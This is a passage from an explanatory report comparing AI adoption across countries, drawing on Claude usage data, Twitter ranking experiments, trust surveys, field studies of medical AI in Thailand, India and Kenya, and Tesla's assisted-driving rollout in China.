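That leaves at most about a quarter of the variation in Claude use, and two-fifths in Microsoft's measure, to be explained by culture, price, language, regulation, rival products and measurement error combined. Culture's influence could be larger, because it may also affect which jobs people do. A society that values schooling may end up with more office jobs, and that effect would be counted under jobs. Still, researchers should check a country's mix of jobs before attributing its low use to culture.

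Comparing American states helps check the comparisons between countries, because the states share a federal government and mostly a language. The proportion of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use between states, while income predicts use less clearly. Occupation therefore seems to matter beyond its link with national wealth.

Some large exceptions remain. Strauss calculates that Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income would predict, which may be due as much to its technology industry as to attitudes. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that, among more than 70 countries, some use three times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" per person as others, and that income alone doesn't explain the gap. Its author heads the company's programme for working with governments,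 which has an interest in the idea that governments can close the gap.

### What people ask for

In August 2025, more than half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Americans asked for help with cooking and meal planning 1.43 times as often as the global average, and Brazilians asked unusually often for legal help and translation. Anthropic connects the coding with India's large software industry and the legal requests with the early use of AI in Brazilian courts. Both explanations are plausible, but the company thought of them after seeing the data.

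Education makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, and personal matters a larger share in richer ones. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found a similar pattern in records from a free chatbot, with schoolwork more common in poorer countries and leisure in richer ones. Since the pattern appears in two separate sets of records, it is unlikely to be specific to Claude's customers. Daepp and Slaughter also found more English than expected in places where AI models served the main local languages poorly. Usage records from these places may therefore show people settling for English when they would prefer another language.

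Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used Anthropic's data to estimate which occupations benefit from AI. Their index is zero if the benefits are spread neutrally across the pay scale and positive if they go mainly to better-paid occupations. It was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 percent of workers are professionals. They conclude that almost all the gains in such countries go to a small group of professionals.

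The data may exaggerate this. Anthropic matches each conversation to an occupation by its task, without knowing the user's job, so a pupil's request for homework help counts as educational work, which is classed as professional. Because coursework conversations are most common in the poorest countries, some of the Tanzanian users who appear to be professionals may be schoolchildren or students.

### Delegating and collaborating

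Anthropic also records how people divide the work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands Claude a task and gives little further input, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks for feedback or tries to learn something. In November 2025, 45 percent of conversations were automation and 52 percent were augmentation.

People delegate more in countries where use is low. This could be because they bring different tasks, some of which are easier to hand over, so Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks. Suppose people worldwide delegate 60 percent of coding conversations and 30 percent of all others. In a country where half the conversations are about coding, we would expect people to delegate 45 percent. If they delegate 55 percent, the mix of tasks doesn't explain the extra 10 points. After this adjustment, delegation in the August data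 was still higher where use was lower.

Anthropic speculates that cultural and economic factors might explain the differences in delegation between countries, or that early adopters everywhere tend to delegate. Experience might also explain them. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users, so a country with many newcomers would delegate more regardless of its culture. Anthropic could test this using its sign-up dates.

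The national differences can also be small. In the figures Tarre reports, 54.5 percent of Australian use was augmentation, compared with 51.4 percent globally. The labels are also uncertain. When Anthropic had two versions of Claude classify the August conversations, one labelled 45 percent as automation and the other 49 percent. This discrepancy matters more for comparisons over time than for those between countries in the same week, unless the model classifies conversations more accurately in some languages than in others.

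### One ranking system in seven countries

Usage logs are much better evidence about causes when the company also runs an experiment. In 2016, Twitter introduced a home timeline ranked for each user by a machine-learning system, but kept a randomly chosen 1 percent of accounts on the old timeline, which showed the newest tweets first. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compares the two groups by who saw tweets from national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2020.

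amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological-timeline users who saw them) − 1

If 20 percent of people with the ranked timeline saw a party's tweets and 10 percent of those without it did, the amplification was 100 percent.

In every one of the seven countries except Germany, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The gap varied widely. In Canada, amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives, while in Britain it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. Amplification could also differ greatly between politicians in the same party.

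Random assignment shows that the ranking caused the extra reach within each country, but not why the gap was wider in Canada than in Britain. The system favoured tweets it expected to get more engagement, so the difference might come from how politicians wrote, how their followers reacted or who used Twitter in each country. "Right" and "left" also cover different policies in Japan and Spain. A company's ranking system can affect public debate differently from country to country even if nobody adapts it.

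Those percentages describe a system that no longer exists. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In January 2026, X released code for a new ranking system. A model based on the chatbot Grok uses people's past activity to predict which posts they will engage with.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2023, after Musk's purchase but before the Grok-based system. American users were randomly assigned to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on several issues in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. Unlike the 2020 study, which measured only what people saw, this experiment measured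 changes in their opinions, but it covers only one country.

### What people say they want and trust

The Moral Machine, an early attempt to survey the world about AI, was a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare if its brakes failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors everywhere tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

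Many visitors to the Moral Machine website were young, male and university-educated, and they had chosen to take part. The site also forced them to pick which of two groups a self-driving car should kill. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that most people preferred to treat the two groups equally when given that option. National differences in the website's answers are therefore a poor basis for programming cars.

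More recent surveys ask about AI in general and sample people more carefully. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, mostly in late 2024. About 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries in early 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 16 percent were more excited than concerned.

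Companies can survey many more countries, but they usually reach only their own customers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews that an AI conducted in December 2025 with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The June edition of Anthropic's index (Anthropic, 2026) reports a smaller survey, begun in April 2026, that is more informative about behaviour because it links the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Over half of them hoped that in ten years they would work with AI in jobs that still felt meaningful, about half hoped AI would take over drudgery, and a third hoped for widely shared economic gains. Only 12 percent of the sample were women and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, so these hopes may not match those of the wider public in any country.

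### Whether trust predicts use

People's stated attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how much they use it when countries are compared. In Pew's survey, 50 percent of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans, yet in August 2025 the two countries used Claude at almost the same rate per person. Australia leads the world in Claude use per person, but in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, Australians were the least likely of the 47 nationalities to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

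*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, about 48 percent of Danes and 18 percent of Romanians had used generative AI (tools that produce text or images), but Romanians trusted AI as much as Danes did, or slightly more. The paper finds that differences in digital skills and in opportunities to use AI at work or in education match the gap in use better than differences in trust do. A comparison of two countries can't prove that these differences explain the gap, but the finding is consistent with what can be inferred about occupation from the usage logs.

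Trust may still matter to individuals. In Anthropic's linked survey, people who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job prospects. Optimism might lead people to delegate, or good results might make them optimistic. An invented example shows how trust can go with use inside every country even though the more trusting country uses AI less:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
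|---|---|---|
| People who trust AI | 40% | 60% |
| Users among those who trust it | 70% | 20% |
| Users among those who don't | 50% | 10% |
| Users overall | 58% | 16% |

In both countries, people who trust AI are more likely to use it. The rich country has more users because its sceptics have office jobs, fast connections and employers who pay for the software. A company might conclude from the national averages alone that trust discourages use. If it had only the individual data, it might pay for a trust campaign in the poor country, where even complete trust would raise use only from 16 to 20 percent.

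What people say about machines can also differ from how they treat them. In the earlier games, players in Japan exploited AI less than Americans did, even though robots are less popular in Japan than in several Western countries.

### The same scale in different countries

Some of the mismatch between attitudes and use may come from how people interpret and answer survey questions. People in some countries agree more readily with survey statements, or avoid the ends of a scale. The word for "trust" may suggest competence in one language and good intentions in another. Respondents may also think of different systems, such as a chatbot in one country and police cameras in another.

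Survey respondents in different countries may also have different standards. Danes trust their government, parliament and legal system more than Romanians do, by 28 to 45 percentage points. The same middling score for AI might therefore place it above most institutions for a Romanian but below them for a Dane.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) presents a way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. Both groups also rated the political influence of fictional people in short stories, and the Chinese respondents gave these people higher ratings too. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating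 with their ratings of the fictional people, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

A survey about AI could use the same method. It might describe a medical chatbot that gives a wrong dose once in every hundred answers, and ask people in each country how much they would trust it. If Danes and Romanians scored this chatbot differently, researchers would need to adjust for the difference before comparing their trust in AI in general.

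## Field studies of medical AI in clinics

Usage logs and surveys mostly describe people who decide for themselves whether to use AI. In a clinic, the health service usually decides, and patients deal with the model through a nurse or doctor. To learn whether such a service works, researchers have to study it in clinics with their usual equipment and queues. Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy has an unusually full record of such field studies. The disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness if not caught early.

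### An accurate program reaches Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Its health ministry aimed to screen at least 60 percent of people with diabetes but reached fewer than half each year, partly because too few people could read the retinal photographs. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested Google's program on photographs that the national screening programme had already taken. The program read 25,326 images from all 13 health regions, and a panel of international specialists determined the correct grades. In the table, sensitivity is the share of images with at least moderate disease that the reader caught, and specificity is the share of the remaining images that the reader correctly passed.

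| | Google's program | Thai graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 74% |
| Specificity | 96% | 98% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 86% | 61% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 93% | 96% |

The adjustment matters because the panel mostly read images on which the program and the Thai grader had disagreed. The researchers at first assumed that both were right whenever they agreed, which hid any disease that both had missed. They then had the panel read 5 percent of the agreed cases and extrapolated from those. After the adjustment, the program misses about 14 of every 100 images with disease instead of 3, though its lead over the Thai graders is as large as before.

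Researchers had already tested the program in the United States and India, and it evidently remained accurate with Thai patients and cameras. Before adjustment, its sensitivity was at least 89 percent in every region, while the graders' sensitivity ranged from 41 to 91 percent.

These figures cover only photographs that both the program and the Thai grader could grade. The researchers excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15 percent) because they were too poor for one or both to grade, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the program's accuracy. A test on stored photographs can leave out the poor ones, but a clinic still has to deal with the patients.

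### Eleven Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's retina and sent the image to an eye doctor, who usually worked elsewhere. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for an answer. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and heard back within days, or occasionally hours. Nurses hoped that the system would improve their own readings. Some also hoped that it would help them with doctors who dismissed their assessments (one said, "They don't believe us").

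The nurse uploaded the photograph to the program and could in principle have a result in less than ten minutes. But the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set standard, since a blur or a dark patch might hide disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

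Refusing poor-quality images improves a model's accuracy but can make the service worse. Suppose a model reads 97 percent of clear photographs correctly and 85 percent of dim ones, and 200 out of 1,000 photographs are dim. If it reads them all, it is right 94.6 percent of the time. If it refuses the dim ones, it is right on 97 percent of the rest, but 200 photographs have no result.

At first, clinics told patients with a rejected image to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thais with diabetes live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work, so this could mean losing a day's work over an eye that the nurse thought was healthy. Nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit the photograph instead, which took time. The share of patients affected could also be higher than the share of images rejected. If the program rejects a fifth of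 images, a clinic that photographs both eyes and refers anyone with a rejected image would refer 20 percent of patients if rejections always came in pairs, and 36 percent if they occurred independently (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

Slow internet connections caused further delays at several clinics because the program ran on remote servers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours.

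The researchers responded mainly by changing the workflow rather than the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team amended the study's rules so that specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided whether to refer the patient. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also gave specialists back some of the work the program was meant to save them. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images better.

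Attitudes to AI seem to have caused little of the trouble in the Thai clinics. Dim rooms and slow uploads seem to explain it better than Thai culture does. Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients did not really mind whether a person or an AI read their images, and cared more about what the visit would be like. When the program worked, nurses could refer a patient with signs of disease at once. Beede said it made one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable".

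### Accuracy in the clinic

Accuracy results from the same period were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients screened with Google's program at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. (Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the program's accuracy, probably this one.) For sight-threatening disease, the program had an accuracy of 94.7 percent, a sensitivity of 91.4 percent and a specificity of 95.4 percent. The retinal specialists who checked every image as a safeguard had almost the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 84.8 percent.

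Slow uploads and long journeys to hospital made the service worse but did not make the program's answers wrong, so its technical performance held up. The sites referred 31.5 percent of patients, a figure that combines people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose images the program could not read. A clinic manager would want a separate figure for each group, because referring someone with disease may save their sight, while referring someone because of a dim photograph may achieve nothing.

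In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that several supposed benefits remained unproven, including that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral. The study's second readers were also retinal specialists, unlike the graders in Thailand's ordinary programme, so routine screening might do worse. Their broadest objection is that finding more disease helps only if the local health system can treat it, which is the final step of the screening service described earlier.

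The newest results from large-scale use come from Aravind Eye Hospital in India, which had screened more than 600,000 patients with Google's program. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 of these patients. For severe or worse retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0 percent and specificity 96.4 percent. The program had graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, which normally also calls for a referral, so Brant and colleagues put the rate of clinically important misses at zero. This is strong evidence that the program still grades photographs accurately years after its introduction, but it does not show how many of the patients with disease went on to have treatment.

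Other programs have done much worse elsewhere in India. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a program that the Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed on images of dilated pupils. Field workers with minimal training went house to house in 20 regions and photographed 11,199 people with handheld cameras, without dilating their pupils. The program found about 63 percent of the eyes that needed a referral, and only about 30 percent of the eyes it flagged needed one.

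*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several AI programs for use in India's public health system. Their sensitivity ranged from 60 to 98 percent, and one had a specificity of only 14 percent, meaning it flagged most healthy people. The program the researchers considered best overall had a sensitivity of 68 percent, so it missed nearly a third of patients with disease, even though a skilled optometrist took the photographs.

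These programs differ from Google's, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to the camera or the person holding it. But AI eye screening in India could look very encouraging based on results from a specialist hospital and discouraging based on results from a village.

### Watson and the local tumour board

Specialists usually agree on what they see in a retina, but the best treatment for a cancer is harder to settle, partly because it depends on what the hospital can supply and what the patient can pay. This problem affected IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system from the 2010s that is now mainly of historical interest. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in other countries. Many of these hospitals tested it by counting how often its advice matched that of their tumour board, the group of specialists who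 together decide on a patient's treatment.

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists the rates of agreement that several of these studies found.

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 96.4% | 91% | 96.9% |
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79.0% |
| Colon | 81.0% | 89% (with rectal) | 89.1% (stage II only) |
| Stomach | no figure | 78% | no figure |

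For lung cancer, agreement was above 90 percent in all three countries, while for breast cancer it varied by 17 percentage points. The type of cancer could matter even more than the country. In the retrospective part of a larger Thai study, agreement ranged from 56 percent for cervical cancer to 94 percent for rectal cancer. Agreement also varied with the stage of the disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that Watson matched the board at a Shanghai hospital in 91 percent of 250 colorectal cancer cases, but in only 72 percent of stage II rectal cancers.

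Regional guidelines explained many of the mismatches in Thailand, and economic constraints were the main reason in one of the Chinese studies. Guidelines differ because national bodies weigh the same trials differently and have different budgets. A drug may also be unavailable in a country or not covered by insurance there. Suppose Watson recommends a drug for 30 out of 100 patients, and the public insurer pays for it for only 10 of them. Agreement could fall by 20 percentage points even if the board thinks the drug is medically the best choice for all 30. A current list of the drugs that the hospital stocks and the insurer covers might fix this, but more medical knowledge would not. For a language model today, using such a list would be a simple case of in-context adaptation.

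Agreement also depends on what researchers count as a match. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the board's choice fell into either of the top two groups. A system that listed many treatments "for consideration" would score well by this standard without helping anyone choose. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports an agreement rate for a different program, the Lung Cancer Assistant, of 57 percent for exact matches and 79 percent when partial matches count.

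Even exact agreement would not show that the advice was correct. Suppose that each patient has one best treatment, that the board chooses it 85 percent of the time, and that Watson agrees with the board in 80 percent of cases. Watson could then be right anywhere from 65 percent of the time, if it repeated all the board's mistakes and added its own, to 95 percent, if it was right in every case where the board was wrong. In the Thai eye study, a program that always agreed with the Thai graders would have missed at least a quarter of the disease.

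Doctors may also agree with a system because they have seen its advice. Boards agreed with OncoDoc2, a program that applies breast cancer guidelines, 73 percent of the time when they worked without it and 93 percent when they used it. The boards may have made better decisions with the program or deferred to it, and researchers would have to follow the patients to find out which.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

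The assistant in the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier is called AI Consult. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used the assistant in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

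Penda therefore redesigned the workflow so that each time a clinician completes part of a patient's record, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to read. A red warning opens in a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, although the clinician still makes the decision.

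*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much of this depended on small details of a consultation. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. Staff watching clinicians at work found that replies had become too slow to be useful, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

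Penda localised the model through its prompt, which described local disease patterns, Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols. Staff adjusted the prompt so that the model did not recommend tests that the clinics lacked. Clinicians still wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and to recommend only drugs they could get. Hospitals had similar complaints about Watson.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the assistant. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the assistant.

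| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% lower | 32% lower |
| Ordering tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower (not significant) | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower (not significant) | 13% lower |

The paper also gives the number of visits needed to prevent one error. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 percent of visits in the later period, and diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 percent. The assistant helped, but the doctors still found fault with the treatment in about half the visits.

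At first, clinicians with the assistant left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it, for whom the software recorded the warnings but did not display them. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to help the others, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers in acting on warnings. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. This suggests that coaching made a large difference, but Penda had also been improving the assistant's prompts and speed during the first month, so those changes may explain part of the drop.

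A more serious limitation is that the doctors judged the written record, and the assistant encouraged clinicians to write more. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, but the record doesn't show whether a clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. Doctors who read the same record also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped conduct it.

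In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the calls reached fewer than 40 percent of patients. Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable measure of quality. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9 percent against 12.3 percent), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

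An infant who died during the first month had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model gave good advice, producing several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. But the software did not yet display red warnings reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after this rollout ended. It involved 103 clinical officers in the same network and followed patients for 14 days. Its main result was no clear difference in treatment failure. The estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

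The trial added no incentives to use the assistant, which may partly explain why an apparently useful tool changed so little. Clinicians ignored the advice entirely in 23 percent of the reviewed cases with red warnings, and experts judged 72 percent of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. A trial that randomly assigned the coaching as well as the software could measure how much each contributes.

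Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the assistant during the earlier rollout. Korom and colleagues found that its users learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. If these clinicians kept that habit, the comparison group made fewer mistakes than clinicians who had never used the assistant would have made, and the trial understates the assistant's value.

Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the assistant, more than the model's cost of about 4 cents per patient. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the cost of running and maintaining the rest of the system.

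Averages can also hide rare but important cases. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits the assistant with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. A few such cases would hardly change the treatment failure rate among more than 9,000 patients. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

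### Few sites and hardly any matched comparisons

A benchmark tests only for problems its designers thought of. Researchers testing Google's program on stored photographs had no reason to measure upload times, and written cases would not have revealed that Penda's clinicians disliked contradicting themselves in front of a patient. Field researchers found these problems by being in the clinics, where they could also see how staff responded and whether it helped.

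The studies cover few sites, and many are unusual. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier rule-based system, along with other quality work, had raised its compliance with guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more from the assistant because they have more errors to prevent. The benefit could instead be smaller if those clinics have nobody to coach the staff or repair the software. The trial's estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics, which suggests that it helps across Penda, but all 16 belong to one private urban network.

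Comparisons between countries are even weaker. Google's program had a sensitivity of 91.4 percent in the Thai clinics and 97.0 percent at Aravind, but these figures don't show whether it works better in India, because they measure different things in different settings. The Thai figure is for all sight-threatening disease, including swelling at the centre of the retina, and comes from primary care. The Indian figure is for severe or worse retinopathy and comes from a specialist eye hospital several years later. A matched study would use the same version of the program, type of camera and definition of disease in both countries, and count unreadable photographs and missed appointments as well as correct answers.

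Good localisation makes it harder to design a study that compares a medical AI's performance between countries. In Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, researchers at 12 London screening sites monitored how often the AI would recall women for further tests and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions. If two countries each tune a system like this, they no longer have the same system. If neither does, the comparison may favour the country that most resembles the one where the developers trained it. Researchers could give both countries the same budget and time to adapt the service, but the results would then depend on the local teams as much as on the model.

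Field studies also become outdated quickly. The Kenyan trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared in 2026. A newer model might give better advice, but the finding that clinicians often disregarded good advice will probably stay relevant longer than the error rates.

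## Driver assistance and robotaxis on foreign roads

A carmaker cannot change another country's roads, so most of the adaptation has to happen in the car. A driver-assistance system (Level 2 automation) steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person in the driving seat watches the road and remains responsible. A robotaxi (Level 4) carries passengers with nobody driving, usually within an area its operator has chosen.

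### What changes at the border

The most visible difference is in signs and markings. At many Chinese junctions, cars turning left can move into a painted area beyond the stop line and wait there while traffic going straight has a green light. Training videos from California would contain few, if any, examples of this.

Written traffic rules can differ even where the signals look alike. In China, a driver facing a round red light may generally turn right if the way is clear. Most of the United States also allows this, but only after a full stop, and Britain does not allow the equivalent left turn. A camera could record much the same image in all three countries, yet the correct action would be different in each. This is known as concept shift, and it cannot be corrected by adding more video from the country where the system was first trained.

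Local road habits are harder to look up than written rules. They include how small a gap drivers will merge into and whether pedestrians expect a car to stop for them. A car that follows every written rule can still surprise the driver behind it. Karpus and colleagues' guess that driverless taxis would become established in Tokyo before New York concerns such habits.

Enforcement determines which driving mistakes people notice. If a car makes the same ten mistakes in two cities, its owner can expect about seven fines in the city whose cameras record 70 percent of mistakes, but probably one or none in the city whose cameras record 5 percent.

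Finally, a government decides whether the service may operate, what it may be called, and whether someone must sit behind the wheel. Whether a system has a permit for a city does not prove how well it drives there.

### Tesla's assisted driving in China

Tesla began selling its "Full Self-Driving" option in China in 2019, at first for 56,000 yuan and later for 64,000, according to 电动知家's *特斯拉FSD国内正式推送，“上线即翻车”上热搜！* (2026), a post from a Chinese motoring blog. For years buyers had little more than basic assistance. In February 2025, Tesla released a less advanced version of its American system, but the rollout soon stopped pending regulatory approval, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

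Owners who tried the 2025 version of Tesla's FSD reported fines for driving in bus lanes and bicycle lanes. One blogger received seven violations, according to *多名博主实测特斯拉FSD V14* (2026), a round-up of road tests by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技.

On an earnings call in January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he had expected trouble with bus lanes in China. He explained that other cars may use them only at certain hours, and that drivers who get the hours wrong are fined immediately. He also said that China did not let Tesla send its driving videos abroad and the American government did not let it train the system in China, so engineers were using publicly available videos of Chinese streets and a simulator.

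A model can learn what a bus lane looks like from public videos, but they are a poor way to learn when the lanes operate on each street. A current list of those hours would probably help more, much as a list of stocked drugs would have helped Watson in Thai and Chinese hospitals. No such list exists for junctions and local driving habits, so limits on data matter more there.

Regulators also objected to the product's name and asked Tesla to change it. Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in China. 人民网's *特斯拉辅助驾驶国内推送* (2026), a commentary from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, dates the change to late May 2026 and says the old name misled the public. The name is a safety matter as well as a commercial one, since a driver who believes the car drives itself may stop watching the road.

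The Reuters report describes Tesla's Chinese service as limited to motorways until December, which contradicts some accounts that treat May 2026 as the Chinese launch.

On 4 December 2026, Tesla began sending the city-driving upgrade to selected cars. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) gives the price as 64,000 yuan, or about 9,500 dollars. The system can handle junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps under supervision, but the driver must take over at toll stations. Cars with Tesla's older computer cannot currently receive the upgrade. Bloggers call the new software V14, the number of the version sold abroad, but Reuters could not immediately identify the version.

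The sources disagree about what the authorities have approved. The People's Daily commentary says the features completed domestic approval before the rollout, while TechNode cautions that the rollout does not establish any broader approval. The day before, Musk had told shareholders he hoped to get approval for Full Self-Driving in China that month. Both accounts may be correct if regulators have cleared this update only as Level 2 assistance. A mandatory safety standard for such systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it covers newly built cars. Manufacturers test and certify their own updates for cars already on the road.

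About 21 months passed between the two releases. Waiting for approval clearly accounts for some of the delay, because Reuters gives it as the reason for the pause. BYD and brands backed by Huawei expanded their city-driving assistance while Tesla waited, so regulators were not blocking such systems in general. But the mistakes of Tesla's first release gave regulators a reason for caution, and the limits on data made those mistakes harder to correct. Legal restrictions can therefore contribute to software problems, and nobody outside Tesla and the ministries can say how many of the 21 months were due to each.

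### First reports from Chinese streets

Several bloggers tested the upgrade on the night it arrived. According to 快科技's summary, they strongly praised the car's handling, saying it accelerated and braked smoothly, passed through gaps with centimetres to spare and made three-point turns without hesitation. Most of their complaints were about local rules and roads.

| What testers reported | What probably caused it |
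|---|---|
| Did not enter the left-turn waiting area | Unfamiliar marking |
| Did not recognise lanes whose direction changes | Unfamiliar sign or marking |
| Stopped at a round red light and would not turn right | Different written rule |
| Waited until every pedestrian had gone | Different habits |
| Slowed to 30 km/h as soon as it passed a temporary 30 sign | Different habits |
| Missed hanging obstacles in complete darkness | Weak perception, a problem in any country |

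The tester counted it as a fault when the car obeyed the temporary sign by slowing down, presumably because other drivers would not have braked so promptly. A developer who removed every "fault" on such a list would make the car's driving more typical of China but, in this case, less lawful. Similarly, many pedestrians would not consider the car's patience with them a defect.

One of the bloggers compared the system to an experienced foreign driver who was new to China and did not yet know the rules. This fits the pattern in the table quite well. The system seems to have carried over its skill at controlling the car from America, but not its knowledge of lanes and lights. However, the reports come from a handful of people who were in their first hours with the software and disagreed about how much had changed. One found a large improvement at very complicated junctions, while another thought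 the new version was much like the previous one.

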